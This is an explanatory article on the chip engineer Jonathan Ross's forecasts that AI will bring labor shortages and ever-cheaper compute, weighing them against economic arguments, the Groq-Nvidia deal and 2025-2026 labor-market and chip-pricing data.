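# Jonathan Ross's predictions about AI, jobs and the economy

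## Who is Jonathan Ross, and what do his economic forecasts rest on?

Jonathan Ross is a computer engineer who started the project that became Google's AI chip, founded the chip company Groq in 2016 (no relation to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI), and joined Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in December 2025. He also makes economic forecasts, almost entirely in podcasts and conference talks, so his reasoning has to be pieced together from transcripts. He expects AI to cause a shortage of workers rather than jobs. He also expects compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, to keep getting cheaper while demand for it never ends.

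### From Google to Nvidia

Ross has neither a high-school diploma nor a degree. He told the investor Chamath Palihapitiya in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* that he dropped out of high school, found work as a programmer, took classes at Hunter College and then moved to New York University. There he took doctoral courses as an undergraduate before dropping out again. Someone he knew from those courses referred him to Google, where he built testing systems for the advertising business and worked with the speech-recognition team in the evenings.

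The evening work became the TPU (tensor processing unit), a chip designed around matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. A vice-president paid for it out of leftover money. Two other teams at Google were building AI accelerators by more traditional methods, one of them under a Turing Award winner. Nobody expected much of the side project, but it won out over both. Palihapitiya wrote in Social Capital's *The future of AI compute* that the TPU came to underpin more than half of Google's computing power. He led the founding investment in Groq, so he is hardly neutral about Ross.

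Ross moved to Google X, the company's lab for speculative ideas, and grew tired of prototypes that never shipped. He says he did not intend to build another chip. He had also built an image classifier, but Google and others were giving away models and software tools for free, and he saw no business in that. A new chip, however, would take a competitor about four years to copy. Palihapitiya wrote the check before the company legally existed.

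Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis, and that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. Nvidia also describes the deal as a non-exclusive licensing agreement, though many reports call it an acquisition. ComSoc Techblog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) lists an early Reuters story, based on a CNBC report, which said Nvidia was buying Groq for about $20 billion. According to Ross in *Jonathan Ross on AI Chips* (2026), a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, the two sides finished the deal on 24 December 2025 and he started at Nvidia the next day. He is now Nvidia's chief software architect. Groq remains a separate company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and still runs its cloud service, but Goldman's *Nvidia's Groq bet* (2025) reported that Nvidia took most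 of the team.

People still have reason to call the Groq deal an "acquisition." The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion more due within a year, about $17 billion in total. Nvidia booked $14.4 billion of that as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset, and companies normally record it when they buy a whole business. According to Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, some former Groq engineers allege in a lawsuit that Groq's board handed Nvidia the chip and the people who built it, and kept billions from other shareholders. Nvidia now has a product from the deal, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of Groq-derived chips that entered full production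 in August 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*.

### Training, inference and two kinds of chip

Ross's economic forecasts rely on the distinction between training and inference. Training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. Companies usually price inference in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. A company can spread the cost of one training run over all later use, but every new user adds to its inference costs.

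Nvidia's GPU is a general-purpose AI chip that handles both training and inference. Groq's chip, the LPU (language processing unit), does only inference. The two differ mainly in memory. A GPU keeps most of a large model in separate memory chips and fetches pieces of it as it works. To get more use from each fetch, the operator groups many users' requests into a batch, which lowers the cost per token but slows the response for each user. The LPU has no external memory. Groq spreads a model over hundreds or thousands of chips, and each chip holds a slice in its own fast memory, does its part of the calculation and passes the result along, like a station on an assembly line. In *An endless demand for compute* (2026), an interview with the former Google employee Julia Turc, Ross said that for one common type of model, a GPU might need a batch of hundreds to make economic sense, while an LPU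 might need a batch of ten.

Ross also often talks about hyperscalers and open-weight models in his interviews. Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Open-weight models, which Ross usually calls "open source", are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### The "success disaster"

The TPU began with a speech model that was too expensive to offer to all of Google's users. Ross told Palihapitiya that in 2012 Google's speech team trained a model that transcribed speech better than people do. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, then told the leadership in two slides that machine learning worked but Google couldn't afford it. Serving everyone would have meant doubling or tripling Google's data centers worldwide for speech recognition alone, which Ross puts at 20 to 40 new ones at about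 a billion dollars each. In the meantime, he told Turc, Google limited the model to its Nexus phones because it didn't have enough compute to serve more users. The dollar figures come from Ross's memory of events twelve years earlier, and Palihapitiya's written version of the story is much the same but leaves them out.

Ross says the same pattern recurred at Google, where people called it the "success disaster". While a team was developing a model, all of its compute went to training. Once the model was good enough to launch, the split flipped to 5 or 10 percent training and 90 to 95 percent inference. This was not because training had shrunk, but because inference had grown ten- or twentyfold almost overnight, and Google could not get enough compute for it. Ross repeated this ratio a year later in Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, saying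 that a typical inference deployment is 10 to 20 times the size of the training one. At GTC in 2026 he explained that training grows with the number of researchers, while inference grows with the number of users, who bring in the revenue.

A second episode at Google taught him that compute could change the quality of an answer as well as the number of answers. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was preparing its Go-playing program AlphaGo for the 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, and a test game had gone badly. Ross's team spent 30 days getting the program to run on TPUs. With the same software, he says, 48 TPUs beat 170 GPUs in 99 games out of 100. In a later interview, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026), he described the gain as a jump from 3,200 to 3,900 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess and Go. A gap of 700 Elo points predicts about 98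 wins in 100, so his two recollections fit together. (The published summary of that interview has the program running on LPUs, which cannot be right, since Groq had yet to build one.)

Together these episodes explain why Ross treats inference as the scarce resource. Serving more users takes more inference, and so does giving each user a better answer. On the podcast Modern CTO, he compared problems that are too expensive to solve now, but would become profitable with enough compute, to financial options that are not yet "in the money".

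The speech recognition story supports Ross's forecast less than he suggests. It shows that a useful model can cost more to run than its owner will spend. It doesn't show that demand is endless, because Google did not charge people for each sentence they dictated, so price did not limit their requests. The shortage also ended once Google built a better chip that made speech recognition affordable. Ross would agree with that part, since he told investors at a conference in May 2026 that every bottleneck gets solved once it is big enough (*The Inference Revolution*, 2026). His forecast therefore also depends on new uses appearing faster than engineers can make the old ones cheap.

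### From compute to labor

Ross connects chips to the whole economy most clearly in his September 2025 interview on 20VC, a venture-capital podcast. He said that labor is the most valuable thing in the economy, and that it is now possible, for the first time, to "add more labor to the economy by producing more compute and better AI". The wording comes from automatically transcribed quotations in *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025), so individual words may be wrong, but the idea matches what he says elsewhere.

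Ross's argument starts from the idea that a business can buy compute to do work it would otherwise hire a person to do. On *Pioneers of AI*, the Masters of Scale podcast, he said that companies now hire people but "also hire LPUs and GPUs", and that the hardware was close to matching minimum-wage workers on cost. Once an AI system can do a job, a company can run more copies of it without training anyone new. Output should then grow with compute, both because more copies do more work and because more compute per question gives better answers. Founderboat's *Jonathan Ross Founder & CEO Grok* (2025) quotes him making the second point about AI companies, which can spend more to improve the product "on each query". If both steps hold, a country or company can grow only as fast as the compute it can get allows.

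In symbols, the premise is L = H + aC, where L is the labor available to an economy, H is human labor, C is the amount of compute, and a is the work one unit of compute can do. H grows slowly because it takes about twenty years to raise a worker. Building chips and data centers raises C, and better models raise a, which is why Ross mentions both "more compute" and "better AI".

The plus sign is the most disputable part, because it treats an hour of machine work as interchangeable with an hour of human work in any job. Suppose an AI system drafts a hundred diagnoses an hour and a doctor has to approve each one. Beyond a certain point, more chips don't lead to more approved diagnoses, because the number of doctors is the limit. So compute limits growth only to the extent that AI can do whole jobs, or that businesses can reorganize the work so that it doesn't have to wait for people. Ross asserts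 the premise more than he argues for it, and how far it holds is an empirical question whose answer can differ between industries.

Ross told *Pioneers of AI* that compute depends on materials, energy and information, and he told 20VC that "you cannot have compute without energy". In his model, a shortage of power stations would limit growth just as a shortage of chips would.

The claim that nothing like this has happened before is too strong, because tractors and steam engines also added something like labor to the economy. At GTC, Ross said that earlier information technologies, such as the printing press and the internet, copy and distribute what people have already made, whereas AI produces answers that did not exist. That distinction is fair, but calculators and spreadsheets produced new answers too. AI differs from them in the range of mental work that a single kind of machine can take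 on.

### The interviews and their dates

The transcripts often lack a date, or carry the date on which somebody uploaded a video. These are the main statements in order:

- About April 2024: the talk with Palihapitiya. The transcript is undated, but Ross was speaking a few weeks after Nvidia announced its B200 chip, which it did in March 2024. He explained training and inference, told the success-disaster story and gave Groq's deployment targets.
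- 17 February 2025: the first of two 20VC interviews, dated by 20VC's *Jonathan Ross, Founder & CEO @ Groq* (2025). The agenda includes why Nvidia loses in inference and why most of the money going into data centers will be lost.
- Probably the first half of 2025: *Pioneers of AI*, with Rana el Kaliouby. She had last seen Ross "in December", and Groq had just signed a $1.5 billion deal with Saudi Arabia. He predicted labor shortages and said that Groq's mission was to drive the cost of compute to zero.
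- 29 September 2025: the second 20VC interview, dated by 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025). It has the premise about labor and a repeat of the labor-shortage forecast.
- Probably 16 March 2026: the GTC talk with the podcaster David Senra. The video went up on 25 March, but Ross said that Nvidia had unveiled the LPX rack on stage "today", and Oreskovic (2026), in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, puts the keynote on that Monday.
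- 12 May 2026: the Sohn investment conference in New York, dated by Hedge Fund Alpha's *Ross and Yetimoglu Make the Case for AI Infrastructure Suppliers*. The transcript carries the upload date, 18 May.
- 11 June 2026: the publication date of the Turc interview, in which Ross predicted "endless demand for compute".

The labor forecast seems to be the newer one. When Palihapitiya asked about jobs in 2024, Ross compared language models to Galileo's telescope and did not mention a shortage of workers.

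Some of these transcripts contain errors. The transcript of the Turc interview swaps the speakers' names for a stretch, so one of Ross's answers appears as Turc's. Turc, not Ross, brought up the phrase "success disaster" in that interview. The 2024 transcript gives the growth of inference as "1020x", but Ross must have said "10, 20x".

### What he was selling

Ross sold inference chips, or access to them, throughout this period, first for Groq and then for Nvidia, and his forecast closely matches his sales pitch. In a 20VC interview, he called labor the most valuable thing in the economy and compute the way to add more of it. In the same interview, he called compute the "most finite resource right now" and said that Groq could make nearly unlimited quantities of it.

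The forecast may still be right. Ross formed the belief before he started the business, when he saw Google run short of inference capacity, and he then spent nearly a decade building a company on the idea. He has also given customers advice that didn't favor a quick sale. When they asked whether they should buy only LPUs, he says he told them to get every GPU they could, because they would need GPUs for training.

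His job seems to affect what he says about chips. In 2024 he told Palihapitiya's audience that an LPU produced tokens at about a tenth of the cost of a modern GPU. In 2026, as an Nvidia executive, he told Turc that a buyer who wants the lowest cost per token should use a GPU, and that the LPU does better at higher speeds. GPUs had improved in between, which may account for some of the change. His view that the world will always want more compute did not change when he moved from Groq to Nvidia, but it suits both companies' interests.

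A subtler problem is that Ross mostly hears from people who want more compute, since those who have enough do not call a chip company. In August 2024 he said that Groq had more demand than it could possibly satisfy. Goldman (2024) reported in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* that 300,000 developers were using Groq's service, but the vast majority of them paid nothing. Groq had opened paid access to little more than 30 customers, which Ross attributed to a lack of capacity, so most of the demand he described was for a free service.

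Ross also faced few skeptics on stage. Palihapitiya had funded Groq, and John Yetimoglu, who shared the platform at the Sohn conference, sat on its board. Senra joked at GTC about having turned down a chance to invest.

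## Why does he expect labor shortages instead of mass unemployment?

Ross expects AI to raise the demand for workers and shrink the supply, so that employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work. He made the argument most fully in 2025 on Masters of Scale's *Pioneers of AI*. He expects people to use services more as AI improves them, and businesses that could never have made money to become worth starting because AI lets them run with fewer employees. He also expects new industries to appear and need workers, as software once did. Meanwhile, he thinks goods will get so cheap that many people will work part-time or retire early.

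Founderboat's summary of his 20VC interview that September lists lower prices for everything "from coffee to housing", people opting out of work, and industries that nobody can imagine yet.

### More calls, fewer agents

Ross's main example came from a conversation with someone who thought AI would take every customer-support job. The man had just had an excellent support call in which AI did everything except the last step, where a human checked that the actions were correct. He told Ross that he normally never called support because it was a terrible experience, but that he would absolutely call more often if it were always this good.

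Better service plausibly brings more calls, but whether it brings more work for people depends on how many more. Human hours equal the number of calls times the length of a call times the human share of each call. If that share falls from 100 percent to 10 percent and calls stay the same length, the number of calls must rise tenfold to keep human hours level. If calls only double, human hours fall by 80 percent.

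The same point applies to any service. Suppose the total burden of a call, including its price and the customer's time and irritation, falls in proportion to the human share s, and the number of calls grows as s^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly demand responds to that burden. Human hours then change by a factor of s^(1−ε). With s at 0.1 and ε at 0.5, hours drop to about 32 percent of their old level. With ε at 1.2, they rise to about 158 percent. Ross's prediction therefore requires ε to be above 1. That seems possible for legal or medical advice, which people go without because of the price. It seems less likely for airline bookings, because customers wouldn't have ten times as many flights to change if calling became easier.

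Ross concluded only that the business will spend more on the service because the service is worth more, even if humans handle a smaller part of each call. But the extra money could all go to compute.

Companies' actions so far look more like the prediction Ross was arguing against. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents had taken over much of the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by about 5 percent between 2024 and 2034. The payments company Klarna resumed hiring people in 2025, a year after saying that its AI assistant did the work of 700 human agents. But it did so because quality had slipped, whereas Ross's argument requires companies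 to hire more people because the AI is good.

### Cheaper goods and shorter weeks

Suppose someone earns $30 an hour, works 40 hours a week, and spends the whole $1,200 on goods. If prices fall by 20 percent, the same goods cost $960, so the person can work 32 hours, or 20 percent less, and still afford them.

This works only if hourly pay stays the same and the worker is content with the same basket. If pay also falls by 20 percent, to $24, the basket again takes 40 hours to earn. If pay stays the same but the worker would rather have more things, 40 hours of work buys 25 percent more, and nobody has left the workforce. Debts make working less even harder, because a mortgage payment set in dollars doesn't shrink when prices fall.

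The condition about pay is more worrying. Wages are a large part of what most things cost, so AI would lower prices partly by letting businesses pay less for labor. People whose work AI takes over would lose income just as goods became cheaper. Those with savings or with jobs that AI can't do could afford to opt out, but employers would most want to keep the workers AI can't replace. Housing is also a poor example of what AI can make cheap, since much of its price in expensive cities is the cost of land.

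The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in 1930. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a hundred years living standards would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. He was right about living standards in the United States but wrong about hours. The average workweek on private payrolls was 34.4 hours in November 2026, including part-timers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Hours fell after 1930, and people now spend more years in school and retirement, so the part of Ross's forecast about working fewer years has better precedent. But people took most of the gain as more consumption. Ross's forecast requires them to choose differently this time, and he does not say why they would.

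### New industries, new firms and the prompt engineer

Ross points out that nobody worked as a software engineer a hundred years ago, and that the people who do so now would not otherwise be sitting at home. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, makes a similar point about farming in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*. Farms once employed about half of American workers and now employ about 2 percent, and the rest found other careers. This is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment but not for a labor shortage, because the country did not run out of workers when machines took over most farm work. Some workers have also lost out in such changes. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* gives the example of Henry Ford's assembly line, which created hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs but left the craftsmen who used to build cars worse off.

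Some evidence suggests that companies using AI grow and hire. *Ignore the doomsayers*, an Arab News commentary by researchers who studied French firms between 2018 and 2020, reports that firms adopting AI increased both sales and total employment. But the data predate ChatGPT, and firms that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt AI.

Ross expects many more firms to appear because he thinks people will eventually program entirely in ordinary language. "Anyone who can speak" will then be able to create a business, which he says will unlock billions of people, including about 1.4 billion each in Africa and India. If he is right, labor could become less scarce, because billions of newly capable people would add to the supply and compete with each other. Their pay might also suffer. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that when automation removes the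 simple tasks from an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, and wages tend to fall. Letting anyone who can speak create a business would be an extreme case of removing the expert tasks.

New firms must also hire people to cause a labor shortage. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America finding that US business applications with clear plans to hire were 4.4 percent lower in January 2026 than a year earlier. Yet applications from "high propensity" businesses, which are likely to take on employees, rose by more than 15 percent. Perhaps founders are starting the kinds of companies that used to hire but planning to run them without staff, though one month of data is too little to tell. Ross may do the same. In *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*,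 Senra suggested that Ross's next company would be just him and AI agents, and Ross replied that it "would probably be AI". Groq had about 450 employees when it made the Nvidia deal, and Ross thinks that learning to manage people set the company back three or four years.

When Rana el Kaliouby asked Ross on *Pioneers of AI* to name a new job that AI was creating, he called prompt engineer "the most obvious". A prompt engineer writes and refines the instructions given to a model. Groq was looking for its first head of prompt engineering, and Ross thought the work was mostly about communication and leadership.

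Prompt engineering was already fading as a job. Bousquette (2025), in the Wall Street Journal's *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete*, reported that searches for the role on the job site Indeed had risen from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30 per million. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, it came second to last among the new roles that companies were considering. Models had become better at interpreting what people meant, and companies were training ordinary staff to write prompts. Ross's own forecast implied something like this, since there is little need for prompt specialists if anyone can direct a computer by talking to it.

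### If compute can supply labor, why would people be scarce?

The hardest problem for Ross's forecast of labor shortages is his own premise that compute adds labor to the economy. More supply normally makes labor less scarce, and an employer who can't find a worker could buy compute instead.

Ross's remark that AI hardware was close to matching minimum-wage workers on cost makes the problem worse. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $8, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $8 for it. That limit falls as compute gets cheaper, and it would reach zero if Groq achieved its mission of driving the cost of compute to zero.

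Ross could reply that compute will stay scarce, so businesses will save it for the most valuable work and hire people for the rest. That would keep people employed, but only if compute stays expensive, in which case goods would not become cheap enough for people to opt out.

Jones has a better answer, which is that the slowest step in a process sets its pace. People often remain that step, as when a doctor has to approve each AI-drafted diagnosis. He says a computer can run in a minute a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced by anything like that factor, because other steps hold it back. Suppose AI reduces nine hours of a ten-hour job to almost nothing. One person can now finish about ten jobs in the time that one used to take. If customers want far more than ten times as many, employers will compete for people who can do the remaining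 hour. Ross's call-center story includes such a step, in which a human checked the AI's work at the end.

This reply makes a shortage possible, but it fails in several circumstances:

- Customers may not want enough extra output, as in the call-center arithmetic.
- The remaining step may be easy, so that plenty of people can do it and pay stays low.
- AI may learn the remaining step too. When Ross said that every big enough bottleneck gets solved, he meant chips and memory, but a costly human step gives engineers the same incentive.
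- AI may be only slightly better or cheaper than the people it replaces. Jones calls this the nightmare: at a call center, workers lose their jobs, customers get worse service and the company saves a little money. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), he argues that automation helps workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

Jones sees nothing in history to suggest that machines will replace all labor. If they did, he says, output would be enormous and the problem would be how to distribute it. Even in his optimistic call center scenario, the agents lose their jobs and find work elsewhere. He expects people to remain useful, which is a weaker claim than Ross's prediction of labor shortages.

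### The labor market in autumn 2026

Ross put no date on his labor forecast, so current figures can only show whether a shortage has begun. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives this picture of the United States:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
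| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |

Unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work, while the number with jobs barely changed. Retirement among an aging population is a more likely cause than the opting out Ross predicts. He expects people to leave work because the cost of living has fallen, but Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) describes Americans as having struggled with inflation for about five years.

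Job openings are the best evidence for Ross's prediction. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). That is about 1.1 for every unemployed person. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that the growth was concentrated in fields that seem vulnerable to AI. Finance and insurance gained 162,000 openings in a month, and professional and business services gained 108,000. Still, openings made up 4.6 percent of all jobs, filled and unfilled, compared with 7.5 percent at the March 2022 peak. The hiring rate did not change, and fewer workers quit, which usually means they are less sure of finding a better job.

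Pay growth also looks too slow for a labor shortage. Average hourly earnings grew by 3.0 percent over the year to November, and employers desperate for staff usually raise pay faster than that. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was near zero. So if a shortage does come, low immigration and retirement could cause it without AI.

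Productivity, the output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, while the labor cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). We should see changes like these early on if Ross's prediction of cheaper goods is right. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and productivity rose by 2.1 percent over a full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War.

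Employers now report slightly less trouble hiring. HCAMag's *Bezos says get ready for talent shortages, not mass AI layoffs* cites surveys by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, in which the share of employers unable to fill roles fell from 77 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2026. The latest survey covered 39,063 employers in 41 countries. Meanwhile, the job cuts that US companies blamed on AI rose from 3,900 in 2023 to 87,714 in the first five months of 2026. That is about 17,500 a month, or about 1 percent of the roughly 1.6 million people whom US employers lay off or discharge each month.

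Average employment figures can hide job losses in particular groups, especially young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found a 13 percent relative decline in employment since late 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for everything that could hurt junior staff in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in tech.

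*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found much smaller effects in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 percent. The data in both studies predate the much stronger AI agents of 2026. More recently, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month, with entry-level workers hit hardest, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*.

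If the ADP result holds up, it fits a mixed version of the bottleneck argument, in which AI does what beginners used to do and experienced people check its output. Employers could then run short of senior staff while graduates struggled to find work, a combination that Ross's single forecast of "labor shortages" doesn't account for.

### Bezos, Huang and Khosla

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made a similar prediction at the VivaTech conference in June 2026. He said AI would create a labor shortage because people have "endless" things they want to do and AI will remove the barriers. Like Ross, he expects productivity to push prices down. Gioino notes that Bezos did not address the layoff figures.

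Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and now Ross's boss, expects AI to change every job and probably lead to a four-day week (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*). At Davos in January 2026, he distinguished a job's purpose from its tasks and argued that automating the tasks makes people better at the purpose (Lokmat Times, 2026, *AI to make routine jobs more productive, skilled workers needed*). His argument is close to Jones's view.

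The investor Vinod Khosla also expects goods to become cheap, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about jobs. He told Fortune that from about 2030 AI will be able to do 80 percent of jobs, and that most of the $15 trillion of US output that pays for labor will disappear, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*. He predicts that by 2040, $10,000 will buy more than $100,000 does now, which would require prices to fall by about 15 percent a year for 14 years. Because he expects people to lose wages, Khosla wants governments to support them, possibly through a basic income or a national wealth fund.

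All four men make money from AI, so self-interest does not explain why they disagree. They differ mainly on whether AI will do whole jobs or only parts of them. Khosla thinks it will do whole jobs. If he is right, people could still stop working, but this would not leave employers short of labor.

### Purpose, decisions and what to teach

Ross told el Kaliouby that he worries less about AI taking jobs, or taking over, than about what happens when people don't have to work. He compared it to growing up with a trust fund, because someone who can sit on a couch all day may never find a purpose. This worry fits his forecast of labor shortages, since he expects part of the shortage to come from people who no longer need a job.

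His other fear is that people will hand their decisions to AI because deciding is hard. He thinks people should hand over the simple ones, since they can make only so many in a day, and keep the important ones. He seems to live this way himself: he lets waiters choose his dinner, and he hasn't had a driver's license since he was 18 because he would rather spend the time thinking. Groq made preserving human agency one of its core missions, though a company that sells AI by the token earns more when people delegate more. Ross did not explain how people would notice when a decision had stopped being simple.

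His advice on education follows from the same idea. He told Senra that schools train children to remember answers, but AI can now supply them, so the valuable skill is asking the right question. He expects workers to lead AI, directing and judging its work instead of doing the work themselves. *Jonathan Ross*, a profile on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, also reports his call for schools to change in this direction.

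This advice is hard to reconcile with his claim that anyone who can speak will be able to build a business. If asking good questions is a rare skill, people who have it will be in demand, but most of those billions won't be able to compete with them. If everyone can do it, there is no reason to expect a shortage of workers who can.

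## If AI keeps getting cheaper, which businesses does he expect to win?

Groq's mission under Ross was "to drive the cost of compute to zero", as he told el Kaliouby on Masters of Scale's podcast in 2025. Groq gave basic access away but still charged customers once they used tokens at the rate a business needs. He compared this to electricity, which hotel guests can use to charge their phones for free but data center operators have to pay for. His stated reason was fairness, because someone with the equivalent of a thousand PhD students has a huge advantage over a competitor without them.

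Ross expects the winners to be companies that sell compute, AI labs that can get enough of it, and businesses that use AI to bring in revenue faster than their rivals. He does not think a good model is enough to build a company on. He is in effect forecasting that the cost per token will keep falling. That cost can't reach zero, since every token takes energy and time on a chip. Groq's investors and paying customers covered its free tier, much as a hotel pays for its guests' electricity.

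### The Jevons paradox

Ross's chip company wants its product to cost nothing, and he cites the Jevons paradox to explain why that wouldn't put it out of business. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that as steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because engines became worth using for many more jobs. Ross applied this to AI in his interview with Turc. In the Chinese transcript in Zhang's *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*, he said that cheaper compute makes unprofitable activities viable and people more willing to experiment. He also expects the use of compute to multiply as AI agents call on other agents.

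Suppose the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was. Total spending stays the same if people use ten times as many tokens, triples if they use thirty times as many, and halves if they use only five times as many. Sellers' revenue therefore grows only if the elasticity ε from the call-center example is above 1. A thirtyfold increase in use would put ε at about 1.5.

Rapid growth in AI use doesn't show that ε is that high. Jevons's argument is about the extra use that lower prices cause, but people also use more AI because the models have improved, and they might have done so at the old price.

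Prices in 2026 make that hard to measure, because they moved in both directions. In early 2025 they seemed to be simply falling. The Chinese company DeepSeek was about to charge less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude, according to Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that the Jevons paradox had struck again. But by August 2026 the best models were getting more expensive, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz pointed out in *There's not enough AI*. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's top Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Within a week of the Fable launch, though, OpenAI cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $1.20. Customers would have to use five times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn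 as much from Luna as before.

Ross's forecast holds up better if we compare models of similar ability. Tunguz calculates that the cheapest competitive models score 84 percent as high as the most expensive ones on a benchmark index of intelligence, at 1 to 5 percent of the cost, so buyers of the most expensive models are paying more for something better. Tunguz thinks total use can keep growing as long as cheaper models take on the work that buyers stop giving the best ones because of high prices.

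The chips have not become cheap either. In a May 2026 conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Jensen Huang said that GPUs Nvidia sold four or five years earlier were rising in price "faster than good wine". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage of compute would push prices up. Ross had expected chips to age quickly. According to the summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips*, he told 20VC that companies should plan to replace them after about a year, instead of writing off their cost over three to five years. He also said that an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate, which can be a long time when compute is scarce.

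Tokens can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. If the rent on a GPU rises by 50 percent while better software and smaller models triple the number of tokens it produces in an hour, the cost of each token falls by half. The savings since 2025 seem to have come largely from getting more out of each chip, which is close to what Jevons described with steam engines. But chip owners can raise the rent and keep part of the savings that would otherwise go to customers.

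### Will the memory shortage solve itself?

Ross warned investors against hunting for the next bottleneck because he thought every big enough bottleneck gets solved. In his May 2026 talk, *The Inference Revolution*, he said the supplier of a scarce part can charge a lot while the shortage is a nuisance, but once it becomes a serious problem, customers have their engineers work on avoiding it. When Yetimoglu asked whether this applied to memory, Ross said it did.

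Ross compared memory to a Giffen good, a staple that people buy more of when its price rises. In his example, when rice gets more expensive, some families can no longer afford steak, so they eat more rice. The comparison doesn't fit memory well. Data-center owners pay more for memory because they have no good substitute, but the higher price doesn't make them want more of it. Other buyers cut back, as they would with most goods.

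Android Authority (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, reported a December forecast by the market researcher IDC. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent, with another fall in 2027. It forecasts about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

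Almost seven months after Ross spoke, memory was still scarce, and IDC expected phone and PC sales to remain weak in 2027. He gave no deadline, so he could still be right. New memory factories take years to build, and companies that already have factories charge high prices in the meantime, so how long the shortage lasts matters to investors as much as whether it ends.

Ross's theory of bottlenecks also conflicts with his use of Jevons. Yetimoglu mentioned that DeepSeek's V4 model had cut the size of the KV cache, the memory in which a model keeps track of a conversation, by 90 percent. That looks like the sort of engineering fix Ross has in mind. But if people respond by running more than ten times as many conversations, or conversations more than ten times as long, they will need more memory than before. If Jevons is right about memory, only more factories will end the shortage.

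### Are models a commodity?

Ross has doubted since 2016 that anyone could make money from models alone. In his 2024 talk with Palihapitiya, *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, he said GPT-4 had led for about a year but the leading models were now "starting to bunch up in quality". He thought DeepSeek settled the matter in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that anyone could download. He told Masters of Scale that no one was still seriously planning a company based purely on the quality of its model, and that "open always wins". Many people agreed with him then, and Fortune (2025) described models that February as increasingly commoditized and asked whether OpenAI could keep its momentum.

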